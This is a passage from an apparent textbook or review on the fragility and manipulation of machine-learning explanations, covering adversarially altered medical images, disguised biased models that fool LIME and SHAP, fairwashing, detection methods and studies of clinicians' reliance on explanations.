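Both gradients are correct, but they don't show that the subscores are nearly tied. Resetting the infection subscore to zero in the first case would lower the output only from 1.00 to 0.99. The Shapley values do show the near tie, but only if the reader sees the numbers. If the screen shows only the top reason, that reason switches from infection to heart failure under all three methods.

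### Why neural networks behave this way

Many neural networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Such a network's output is piecewise linear, meaning it forms a surface of flat pieces joined at creases. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at a crease, but the output doesn't jump because the pieces meet there. The function in the example has two pieces, with a crease where the subscores are equal. A large network has an enormous number of pieces, so a small change to an image can easily cross a crease.

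Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, first showed that small changes to an image can easily change its explanation. They pointed out that images are especially vulnerable because they have so many pixels, and changes too small to see in any one pixel can add up. A linear model would not have this problem, because its gradient is the same everywhere. They also found that the direction in which the explanation changes fastest can be at right angles to the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, which is why an alteration can change the explanation without changing the prediction.

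One study tested 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 brightness levels out of 255 left the predicted labels the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The change looked less dramatic than that figure sounds, since the maps of important pixels kept much the same overall shape. Deliberate changes of the same size altered the maps far more. In one picture of a truck, they moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck.

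Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by making an image's saliency map match a target they chose. They gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat, and made another picture's map spell out "this explanation was manipulated". This worked for six explanation methods, with 100 images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by only about 0.001.

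Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the explanation methods are not broken. Each map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at a given image, but that sensitivity changes abruptly between images that look identical. Even a correct map is therefore not much use to a radiologist who wants to know which part of the lung led to the prediction, because an identical-looking X-ray would have produced a different map.

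### Redirected maps on chest X-rays

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested the same weakness on medical images. They used 191,229 frontal chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset, and kept 202 for testing. They trained two common networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, to detect five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They then tried to shift the saliency maps towards a meaningless square in the top right corner without changing the predictions.

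They measured the networks' performance by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it. They compared maps using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. These are the averages over the five findings, with the range across the two networks where they differ:

| Method | AUC before and after | Similarity to the original map | Similarity to the square |
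|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.88 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.88–0.94 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

The other three methods gave similar results. For all seven methods and both networks, the new map was more like the square than like the original map.

Zhang and colleagues also did the reverse, changing the predictions while keeping the maps nearly the same. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) fell from 67.1% to 2%, but the maps still highlighted much the same areas. Across the test images, AUC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, which means the networks almost always ranked X-rays without a condition above X-rays with it. A familiar-looking map therefore doesn't show that the prediction is sound.

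They repeated this reverse test on a vendor's research prototype without access to its internals. The prototype's AUC fell by 8.6%, while its maps kept a similarity above 0.88. This is weaker evidence, because a modest change in predictions might reasonably come with a modest change in maps. They did not report redirecting the prototype's maps to a chosen target.

Two radiologists then looked at 270 pairs of original and altered X-rays and tried to pick the altered one in each pair. The radiologist with 15 years of experience was right 44.8% of the time, and the one with 2 years, 23.3%. The study concludes that the alterations are hard to spot and suggests that experience may help. But guessing would give about 50%, and 23.3% is too far below that to be bad luck, so the result does not show that the images were indistinguishable. Perhaps the less experienced radiologist could see a difference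 and consistently chose the wrong image, or perhaps the radiologists could decline to choose.

### Newer results and ordinary noise

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, note that these attacks received little attention because most required access to the model's internals, which made them seem impractical. Their method needs only the model's predictions and explanations. They measured the total change in a map as a percentage of the original map, so a figure can exceed 100%. At one of the mildest settings, SHAP maps changed by 49.0% for a ResNet-18 network and by 88.6% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. In both cases, the model's confidence changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

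Random noise of comparable strength changed the same maps by 41.9% and 41.1%. The deliberate alteration therefore changed the older network's maps only slightly more than noise did. The transformer's predictions were more stable than the older network's, but its explanations were much easier to disturb on purpose.

That comparison matters for hospitals, because scans vary all the time without anyone tampering with them. Scanner settings change the contrast, sensors add speckle, and storage systems compress files. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, compared these ordinary changes with deliberate ones of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255. They used skin, retinal and chest images, eight networks and ten explanation methods. These are the results for one network, ResNet-50, on the skin images, where its accuracy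 was 91% before any changes:

| Change to the image | Accuracy | Similarity of Grad-CAM++ maps | Similarity of SmoothGrad maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, keeping the prediction | 91% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle | 73% | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) scored well under lower contrast but poorly under deliberate changes. Its lower scores under compression and speckle are harder to interpret because the network's accuracy also fell. Some predictions must therefore have changed, and a map should change when the prediction does.

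Oddly, the scores in the SmoothGrad column are almost identical however the image was altered. One likely reason is that SmoothGrad adds random noise, so its maps would differ somewhat even between two runs on the same file. Anyone testing a map's sensitivity to the input should first rerun the unaltered image, as in the stability test in the previous section, and count only the change beyond what that rerun produces.

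Some methods did much better. AttnLRP, a method for transformers, kept a similarity of at least 0.96 under deliberate changes to retinal images for all four transformers. On skin images its scores were lower, between 0.71 and 0.95. The vulnerability depends on the combination of network, method and image type, so a hospital can't assume that a result for one combination applies to its own.

These results also mean that a changed map is not evidence of tampering. An investigator needs the original file from the scanner to tell whether somebody altered a scan, which is one reason to secure and log that file.

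### Who might alter a medical image or record

Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that the US health system gives people a motive and an opportunity to alter medical inputs. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, an article on ophthalmology, summarizes their case. The motive is often money. Government guidelines may require coverage of a procedure once a patient meets certain criteria, so whoever gets paid for the procedure benefits if software finds that the criteria are met.

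Medical images are open to manipulation partly because experts often disagree about borderline cases, which makes a wrong output hard to prove. Medical imaging is also highly standardized, so an alteration does not have to keep working when the lighting or camera angle changes. Many medical systems use the same few network designs, so an alteration that works on one may work on others.

*Rebirth of Distributed AI*, a review of digital health research, mentions insurers that would use AI to decide on reimbursement requests worth billions of dollars. *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning* warns that a fraudster could make a healthy person's lung scan register as COVID-19 to get insurance money.

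All of these schemes depend on changing the prediction. Changing only the explanation is worthwhile when a person is going to read it and act on it. Here are two invented cases:

- **A clinic wants approval for an eye procedure.** The insurer's software already says that the patient qualifies, but a reviewer rejects claims if the heat map highlights nothing convincing. The clinic has a reason to make the map highlight a plausible spot of damage.
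- **A patient sues over a missed tumour.** The software flagged the scan at the time, and both sides will recompute its saliency map from the stored file. If the new map highlights a rib instead of the tumour, the hospital can argue that the warning was no help to its radiologist.

In both cases, the person altering the file needs access to it before the software runs. A company that controls the model has easier ways to produce a misleading explanation.

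The fraud schemes described here are hypothetical, and researchers made all the altered images for their own experiments. The experiments show that such alterations are possible, but not how often anyone makes them. Ordinary noise affects every scan, so a hospital should suspect noise first when an explanation map changes, unless somebody who handled the file had something to gain.

### Averaging over small random changes

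The simplest defence is to add a little random noise to the input many times and average the resulting attributions. SmoothGrad does this with gradients. In the example with two subscores, each noisy copy credits whichever subscore happens to be larger. If the noise in each subscore follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average credit to infection is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

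where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.1, infection gets 0.53 and heart failure 0.47 at (1.00, 0.99). At (0.99, 1.00) the two figures swap. Each attribution has moved by about 0.06 instead of 1, and the near tie is now visible. The top reason still switches, though, so averaging helps only if the reader sees the numbers.

Averaging also takes more computation, because SmoothGrad typically runs the network on 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input. Even with 50 copies, infection would rank below heart failure at (1.00, 0.99) by chance in about three out of ten SmoothGrad explanations.

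Too much noise also makes the explanation less faithful. For example, a patient may have subscores of 1.00 for infection and 0.70 for heart failure, where small changes in the heart failure subscore don't affect the model's output. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the explanation assigns 0.98 to infection, which is about right. Raising the standard deviation to 1 reduces infection to 0.58 and gives heart failure 0.42.

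Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative that rounds off the creases in the network before computing the gradient. It needs only a single pass through the network. For a network with one layer, they proved that this gives the same result as averaging over a particular kind of random noise. They also proved a limit on how far an explanation can move between two inputs, *p* and *p*₀, that have the same output:

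$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0)$$

*h* is the gradient, scaled to length 1, and *d* is the distance between the inputs along the surface on which the output stays constant. λ_max is the sharpest bend in that surface, β sets how sharp the creases are, and *C* depends on the network's weights. In the example, the inputs with an output of 1.00 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle. The two patients are on either side of the corner, 0.02 apart along the lines. A perfect corner is infinitely sharp, so there is no limit on the change. With β = 10, the attributions at (1.00, 0.99) become 0.52 and 0.48.

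The hospital still makes its predictions with the unsmoothed model, so the smoothed explanation describes a slightly different model. That may be acceptable if the reader knows about the difference and it is small.

The evidence for smoothing is mixed. Dombrowski and colleagues found that both kinds of smoothing made maps substantially harder to manipulate, even when the attack targeted the smoothed map directly. In Repetto and colleagues' skin image results, plain gradient maps kept a similarity of 0.29 under deliberate changes, compared with 0.62 for SmoothGrad. But on the chest X-rays, Zhang and colleagues redirected SmoothGrad maps almost as easily as plain ones. Smoothing is worth using against ordinary noise, but it isn't reliable protection against deliberate tampering.

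### Certified explanations

A defence that withstands one attack may fail against a better one. A certified explanation avoids this problem by guaranteeing that part of a map will stay the same under any change to the input up to a stated size. Earlier certificates gave a single similarity score for the whole image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) introduced certificates for individual pixels.

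Their software makes 100 noisy copies of an image, computes a map for each, and marks every pixel as inside or outside the top K%, for example the top 10%. If a pixel gets the same mark in more than 75% of copies, by a statistically significant margin, the software certifies it. Otherwise it leaves the pixel unclassified. The certificate holds with 99.9% confidence, but it applies to the map combined from the noisy copies, not to the original map.

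The guaranteed size of change is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)=0.15\times0.674\approx0.10$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and τ is the 75% threshold. To measure the size of a change, the method squares the change in every colour value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The images had 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 steps, a change of size 0.10 is enough to move only about 650 of them by a single step. Moving all of them by 2 steps, the limit in the experiments on skin images, would have a size of about 3, or 30 times the guarantee. A certified map may well survive larger changes, but the certificate does not promise it.

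Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five networks. When the methods scored the input pixels directly, most gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, did best, followed by LRP, which passes the prediction's score backwards through the network. The methods generally did better when they scored a late layer of the network instead, but they gave coarser maps.

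Certification also takes a lot of computation. RISE runs the network on 6,000 masked copies of an image to make one map, so making maps for 100 noisy copies requires 600,000 runs. Because of this, the researchers tested only 100 images. None were medical, and the networks had classified all of them with high confidence. Raising the threshold from 75% to 95% would give a larger guarantee for the same noise, but with 100 noisy copies the share of certified pixels fell to zero for nearly every method.

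A certified map can also be uninformative. At the late layer of ResNet-18, plain gradients had some of the highest shares of certified pixels because they produced almost the same grid pattern every time. When the researchers put four pictures of different objects in a grid and asked for an explanation of one, the certified gradient maps did no better than chance at highlighting the right picture.

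## How a biased model can receive an innocent explanation

A provider that controls the model can produce a misleading explanation without altering anyone's record. It can build a model that discriminates, run ordinary LIME or SHAP software on it, and still give people a list of harmless reasons. The 23-year-old man at the bail hearing might see his earlier arrests at the top of his list even though the model scored him by his race.

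A biased model can receive an innocent explanation because LIME and many forms of SHAP run the model mostly on artificial cases. SHAP fills in a missing input with another person's value, so it might combine one defendant's age with another's work history and score a 19-year-old who has worked for 30 years. Since no such defendant will ever appear in court, the model can produce any output for this case without changing a real decision, but that output still changes the explanation.

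### Two inputs that always agree

A model with two yes/no inputs is enough to prove this. Suppose that $x_1$ is 1 if a defendant belongs to a certain racial group, and $x_2$ is 1 if he lives in a certain neighbourhood. In this invented city, everyone in the group lives in the neighbourhood and nobody else does. Half of all defendants are therefore (0, 0) and the other half are (1, 1). Here are the scores from three models, where 1 means high risk:

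| Defendant | Does he exist? | Model $x_1$ | Model $x_2$ | Model $x_1 \times x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **SHAP values for (1, 1)** | | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The three models make the same decision about every real defendant, but SHAP attributes the high score to race, to neighbourhood, or equally to both, depending on the model.

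The reference data are all the defendants, whose average score is 0.5 under each model. SHAP therefore has 0.5 to divide for a defendant who scores 1. Let *a* be the model's score for (1, 0) and *b* its score for (0, 1). If SHAP fixes only race at 1, half of the reference cases supply a neighbourhood of 0 and half supply 1, so the average output is (1 + *a*)/2. If it fixes only neighbourhood, the average is (1 + *b*)/2. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

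$$\phi_{\text{race}}=\tfrac12\left[\tfrac{1+a}{2}-\tfrac12\right]+\tfrac12\left[1-\tfrac{1+b}{2}\right]=\frac{1+a-b}{4}$$

$$\phi_{\text{neighbourhood}}=\frac{1-a+b}{4}$$

The real decisions fix the total at 0.5, but SHAP divides it based only on *a* and *b*, the model's scores for people who do not exist. If the model can output any number for these people, SHAP can attribute any amount to race.

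Each of these explanations correctly describes its own formula but could still mislead a reader. A company that fears an audit could replace the model $x_1$ with $x_2$, which would cut the attribution to race from 0.5 to 0 without changing any defendant's score.

The version of SHAP that fills in missing inputs only from matching cases never creates (1, 0) or (0, 1), so *a* and *b* have no influence and all three models get (0.25, 0.25). But it attributes half the gap to race even in a model that doesn't use race, just as it gave credit to the nurse's rating that the ward's formula didn't use.

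### Models that hide their use of race or gender

Two inputs rarely agree perfectly in real data. But real records have many inputs, and the artificial combinations that explanation methods test are often easy to recognize. In 2020, Slack and colleagues used this to hide models whose decisions depended only on race or gender. The disguised models used race or gender for cases that looked real and switched to a harmless decoy input for cases that looked artificial.

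The tests used records of 6,172 Florida defendants with COMPAS scores, crime statistics for 1,994 US communities, and 1,000 German loan applications. The models used race in the first two datasets (for communities, the white share of the population) and gender in the loan data. The decoys were random inputs unrelated to race in the first two datasets, and the loan payment as a share of income in the third.

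| | Defendants | Communities | Loan applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases in which race or gender lost first place** | | | |
| LIME, one decoy | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP, one decoy | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| LIME, two decoys | Nearly all | Nearly all | Not tested |
| SHAP, two decoys | 67% | 71% | Not tested |
| **Decisions that matched the original model** | | | |
| Model disguised against LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
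| Model disguised against SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The disguise worked almost perfectly against LIME. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the decoy's went from 0 to 0.42. The disguise worked less well against SHAP when there were two decoys, and race still ranked first for about a third of defendants. Slack and colleagues explain that SHAP's attributions must add up to a fixed total, so when no single input accounts for a prediction, SHAP tends to spread the credit over several.

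Fooling SHAP also changed some of the model's decisions. In the communities data, the disguised model disagreed with the original in a quarter of cases, probably because it mistook some real communities for artificial ones. A provider that wanted to discriminate would therefore have done so inconsistently.

Rerunning the explanation with other settings did not expose the bias, whether the change was to the width that LIME uses to weight its copies or to the number of typical cases in SHAP's reference data. Changing the method was more useful, because models disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP, though models disguised against SHAP sometimes fooled LIME as well.

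These models were deliberately extreme. The biased COMPAS model in the experiments rated every African-American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk, so a simple count of decisions by race would have exposed it. A real biased model is more likely to add a few points for race to a score that depends mostly on other things. The experiments did not test how well the disguise would hide this subtler bias.

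### Retraining a model to lower an attribution

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues retrained working neural networks to look less dependent on a chosen input, such as gender. After retraining, a tiny change in the number coding gender made almost no difference to a network's output for the people in its training data.

A gradient measures how a model's output responds to a tiny change in an input. If the data code men as 1 and women as 0, the output can be flat near both values and still differ between them, and a gradient would miss that difference.

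The retraining lowered the sensitive input's rank under six explanation methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and an approximation of SHAP, and barely changed the model's accuracy. In the US census data, it moved gender out of the top inputs for thousands of people. The effect also appeared for people whose records the researchers had not used for retraining.

It is less clear what the retrained networks were doing. If swapping a person's gender still changed the output a lot, exact Shapley values would normally show it, so the networks may have relied less on gender itself and more on other inputs that reveal it. Dimanov and colleagues found that the retrained networks were more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive input held constant. They take this as evidence that the retrained networks still used that input.

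They also give an example with five people that involves no deception. A model ignores gender and gets one decision wrong, refusing the only woman, who deserved to be accepted. It accepts the two men who deserved it and correctly refuses the other two. The attribution to gender is zero, which is faithful to the model, but this doesn't prove that the model is fair, because it accepted every deserving man and refused the only deserving woman.

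### Choosing the reference data to hide discrimination

A change of reference data made in good faith can reorder a list of reasons, as it did for the ward patient. A provider can also get the attribution it wants by picking individual reference cases, without changing the model. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* how hard this can be to notice.

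Here is an invented example. A lender's model gives a score of 80 to every man and to every woman with a high income, but only 60 to women with a low income. An auditor wants to know why a low-income woman scores 20 points less than the lender's male customers. The answer depends on which men SHAP compares her with:

| Man in the reference data | His score | Attribution to her sex | Attribution to her income |
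|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80 | −10 | −10 |
| Low income | 80 | −20 | 0 |

If half of the men have high incomes, the average attribution to sex is −15. If the lender sends the auditor only high-income men, the average shrinks to −10. The auditor can't spot the selection by comparing scores, because every man scores 80.

The trick works here because the effect of sex depends on income. If the model took 20 points off every woman's score, the attribution to sex would be −20 no matter which men the lender picked.

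Laberge and colleagues imagine an audit in which the auditor already knows that the model favours one group. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate differences between the groups, and the auditor uses SHAP to check. For privacy reasons, the auditor gets the model's predictions for everyone but full records for only a sample of each group, which the company chooses.

The researchers ran 46 such manipulations on four datasets, with samples of 200 people or communities. The attribution to the sensitive input typically shrank by about 90% on the COMPAS data and a bank's marketing data, and by about 50% on the census and communities data. In one census example, gender went from having the most negative attribution to ranking sixth.

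The auditor used two standard statistical tests to compare the predictions in each sample with those for the whole group. The tests raised false alarms on no more than 5% of honest samples, as intended, but they consistently missed the manipulation. The trial was demanding because the company knew the tests and discarded any sampling method that they caught too often. The model and the software were both genuine, so the auditor could also reproduce the company's SHAP values exactly. Reproducing an explanation therefore proves little if the provider chose the reference data.

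The company could also draw random samples repeatedly and send the one with the lowest attribution for the sensitive input, but this reduced the attribution much less in the same computing time. The main version of the stronger method hides only one sensitive input at a time, and it works only on the kind of SHAP that mixes values from different people. The method would also fail if the auditor drew the sample.

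### Fairwashing with a simplified model

Some providers explain a complicated model with a simple one that imitates it, such as a short list of if-then rules. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced its title word as a term for creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company faces complaints from a group of people and searches through many rule lists for one that agrees with most of the model's decisions about the group but looks much fairer than the model.

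They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of one of the model's predictions, such as a high income. From the lists with at most half of the original gap, they picked the one that agreed with the model most often:

| | Census incomes | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the original model's decisions | 13 points | 17 points |
| Gap in the rule list's decisions | 5.8 points | 8 points |
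| Decisions on which the two agree | 90.8% | 74.8% |

The reoffending result is a weak deception because the rule list contradicts the model for one person in four. The census result is more worrying, since many auditors would probably accept 91% agreement from a simple summary. But in both cases, an auditor who has the model's actual decisions and knows each person's group can calculate the real gap directly.

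A single complainant is much easier to mislead, because the company needs only a rule list that gives the right answer for her and looks fair among people similar to her. The researchers looked for such lists for 2,634 women in the census data and 285 Black defendants. With the strongest emphasis on fairness, they found one for every person, and the lists for the women showed no gap. If a lender tells the car loan applicant that it refuses anyone with less than three years of credit history, the rule may fit her case and still not be the one the lender uses.

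Testing the rule lists on new people may not expose the misleading ones. The lists did agree with the model slightly less often on new people than on the people who had complained, but Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that misleading simplified models can also work for new people, and even for other complicated models. They concluded that detection will be difficult and suggested instead measuring how much opportunity a provider has to deceive. This means finding how widely unfairness varies among all the simple models that agree closely with the original, since a wider range gives the provider more freedom to choose a misleading one.

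A company can also falsify the decisions it reports to an auditor. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests a check for inconsistencies in the reported decisions. In the census data, the simulated company altered just enough decisions to bring one group's rate of favourable decisions up to 80% of the other's. The check had an 80% chance of catching random alterations, but only a 57% chance of catching those made by shifting scores.

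### Catching a disguised model

#### Unusual decisions on artificial cases

A disguised model follows one rule for real cases and another for artificial ones, so its decisions on artificial cases often clash with its decisions on the most similar real cases. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, built a detector that looks for this clash. It first learns what the model normally decides for each kind of case, using real cases that the auditor has collected. It then measures how much more the model's decisions depart from that pattern on artificial cases than on other real ones.

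They tried it on the three datasets that Slack and colleagues had used, with three undisguised models and five disguised ones for each explanation method. A higher score is more suspicious:

| Source of the artificial cases | Undisguised models | Disguised models |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

With the right cut-off, the detector catches every disguised model and raises no false alarms. But for LIME the cut-off has to fall between 0.11 and 0.12, and the researchers identified that range after seeing the scores. An auditor testing an unfamiliar model would have to choose the cut-off in advance. The margin for SHAP is much wider, though eight models are too few to estimate how often the detector would wrongly flag an honest company's model.

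The software can also discard artificial cases on which the model's decisions look out of place, replace them with more realistic ones, and recompute the explanation. On the COMPAS data, this revealed that the model relied on race.

The detector needs few real cases, and using only 10% of the COMPAS data hardly weakened it. Its results became consistent with about 1,000 artificial cases in total, a small fraction of the millions that LIME or SHAP would create to explain every case in the test data. An audit could still be expensive if the company charges for each query, and a sudden burst of strange queries could alert the company. Carmichael and Scheirer assume that the company does not know when the audit is happening. They did not test a company that uses its disguise only some of the time, which they expect would be harder to catch.

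#### Combining LIME and SHAP

LIME works until the disguised model recognizes artificial cases quite accurately, and then fails abruptly, whereas SHAP starts to fail earlier but more gradually. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) tried to combine the strengths of both by multiplying each input's LIME attribution by its SHAP attribution.

On the COMPAS data, the combined score identified race more reliably than either method alone across a wide range of disguises. It still became less reliable as the disguised models got better at recognizing artificial cases, and those are the models that should worry an auditor most.

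The product is also hard to interpret. The paper says that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but they can be negative. If LIME and SHAP both give an input a negative value, meaning that it lowered the score, their product is positive, and a reader could easily conclude that the input raised the score. The combined score is therefore better used as a warning sign than as an explanation in a patient's notes or a letter to an applicant.

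Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it only on disguises designed to fool either LIME or SHAP alone. They had planned to build one aimed at the combination, but found the task too large for their project.

#### Explanations that use only real decisions

The most direct way to defeat these disguises is to avoid artificial cases. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses a record of real cases and the model's decisions about them. The method fits a formula that predicts the decisions by adding up a contribution from each input. It randomly hides some inputs during fitting so that the formula still works with partial information. An input's attribution is how much knowing its value should change a person's guess about the model's decision.

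Rule of Thumb, applied to disguised models for the same three datasets, ranked race or gender first for every defendant and every loan applicant, and for 89.5% to 91% of communities. In nine of the ten experiments, the method the disguise targeted ranked race or gender first in at most 4% of cases. The exception was SHAP on the COMPAS data with two decoys, which ranked race first for 35% of defendants, close to the one-third that Slack and colleagues found.

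In the two-input example, Rule of Thumb would use only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it would give the same explanation for all three models. Scores for imaginary defendants would not distort that explanation, but it would not show whether a model uses race or neighbourhood. A large attribution to race shows that the decisions correlate with race. That could help a plaintiff who claims disparate impact, but it does not prove that race was an input to the model.

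Rule of Thumb can help people who are not allowed to run the model. Rawal and colleagues point out that Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives regulators access to the datasets for high-risk systems, but normally doesn't let them test the model on new cases. Auditors without that access often train an imitation of the model and explain the imitation instead. The researchers built five imitations of Amazon's product rankings, all with an accuracy between 69% and 72%. SHAP ranked whether the product was one of Amazon's own brands as the most important input in all five, but ranked the other inputs differently in each. Amazon could therefore argue that an unfavorable finding came from the imitation and not from its own model.

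### Checks that the provider knows about

A provider that goes to the trouble of disguising a model will probably also read about the methods for detecting it. The table shows what each check requires and whether researchers tried it against a provider who was prepared for it:

| Check | What the auditor needs | Tried against a provider who knew of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing predictions in the reference sample with everyone's (Laberge and colleagues) | Predictions for everyone, and the ability to run the model on the sample | Yes, and it consistently failed |
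| Looking for unusual decisions on artificial cases (Carmichael and Scheirer) | The ability to run the model many times, and a separate set of realistic cases | No |
| Multiplying LIME by SHAP (Chauhan and colleagues) | The ability to run the model on artificial cases | No |
| Rule of Thumb (Rawal and colleagues) | Real cases and the model's recorded decisions about them | No |

Rule of Thumb looks like the hardest of these to evade, because a provider would have to change real decisions or tamper with the record of them. Changing the decisions could mean discriminating less. Tampering may be easier, because a provider that chooses which records to hand over could leave out revealing ones, much as the company in Laberge and colleagues' audit chose its reference cases. Rawal and colleagues did not test this.

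For now, a positive result from one of these checks is a good reason to investigate, but a negative result is much weaker evidence that nothing is hidden. That evidence is weakest when the provider knew which check the auditor would use and chose the data to suit it. An auditor who can run the model should therefore also test the disputed input directly, by changing it in ways that keep the record realistic.

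## What misleading explanations do to human decisions

A misleading explanation does harm only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a hospital's software wrongly recommends azithromycin for a typhoid patient and gives platelet count and age as the reasons. If the doctor prescribes it, the reasons may have convinced her, or she may have followed the recommendation without reading them. If she never read them, an accurate explanation would not have helped the patient.

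People can rely too much on software even when it gives no explanation, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers often measure it as overreliance, which is how often people agree with the software when it is wrong. Underreliance is how often they disagree with it when it is right. An explanation that makes people agree more often, whether the software is right or wrong, increases overreliance and reduces underreliance. It can therefore raise average accuracy while causing more errors in the cases where the software is wrong.

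To measure what a false explanation adds, researchers have to keep the recommendation the same and change only the explanation. Here are invented results for four groups of doctors who all see the same typhoid patient, for whom azithromycin is the wrong drug:

| What the doctors see | Share who prescribe azithromycin |
|---|---|
| The patient's record | 20% |
| The record and the recommendation | 45% |
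| The record, the recommendation and a faithful list of reasons | 48% |
| The record, the recommendation and a false list of reasons | 55% |

The recommendation alone adds 25 points. Giving reasons with it adds 3 more, and making those reasons false adds another 7. A researcher who compared only the group with no recommendation and the group given false reasons would find a gap of 35 points and might attribute all of it to the false reasons. None of the experiments described below has all four groups, so each addresses only part of the question.

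### Prescribing

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and 12 with recommendations that the researchers had made up. A third of these recommendations named a drug that experts considered a poor choice, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

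The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation
- a placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on patients' diagnosis codes
- a list of four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction
- rules of thumb from experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated each antidepressant for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). A clinician's accuracy is the average rating of the drugs they chose. With no recommendation, the clinicians scored 0.357. These are their scores with one:

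| Explanation | Good recommendation | Bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians' accuracy was 0.357 without a recommendation. A bad recommendation with no explanation lowered it by 0.059, and accuracy was another 0.036 lower when the bad recommendation came with a list of features. The list was the only one of the four kinds of explanation to give a score significantly below 0.357. But the researchers do not report a significant difference between the list and no explanation, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.214 to 0.310 for the list, 0.250 to 0.345 for no explanation). The experiment therefore shows that bad advice with a list of features does harm, but not that the list made the bad advice worse.

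There was also no model behind the recommendations, so the lists could be neither faithful nor unfaithful. The experiment therefore can't show whether doctors respond differently to unfaithful lists than to faithful ones.

The clinicians showed little sign of recognizing bad recommendations. They were about as confident in their choices after bad recommendations as without any, and they rated bad recommendations only slightly less helpful than good ones (3.40 versus 3.52 out of 5).

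Many clinicians in the experiment ignored the software. Its recommendations alone would have had an accuracy of 0.667, but the clinicians who saw them averaged 0.356, the same as without them. Clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Accuracy fell slightly as familiarity rose, probably because two thirds of the recommendations were good and the clinicians most familiar with machine learning rejected good ones along with bad.

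#### Doses in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, compared a plain recommendation directly with an explained one. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor handled 16 cases, some without help and some with one of three kinds of information. The table gives the average difference from the doses that doctors chose without help:

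| Information shown | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that other doctors had prescribed | 70 | 0.04 |
| The AI's recommended doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| The AI's recommended doses with a feature attribution | 85 | 0.05 |

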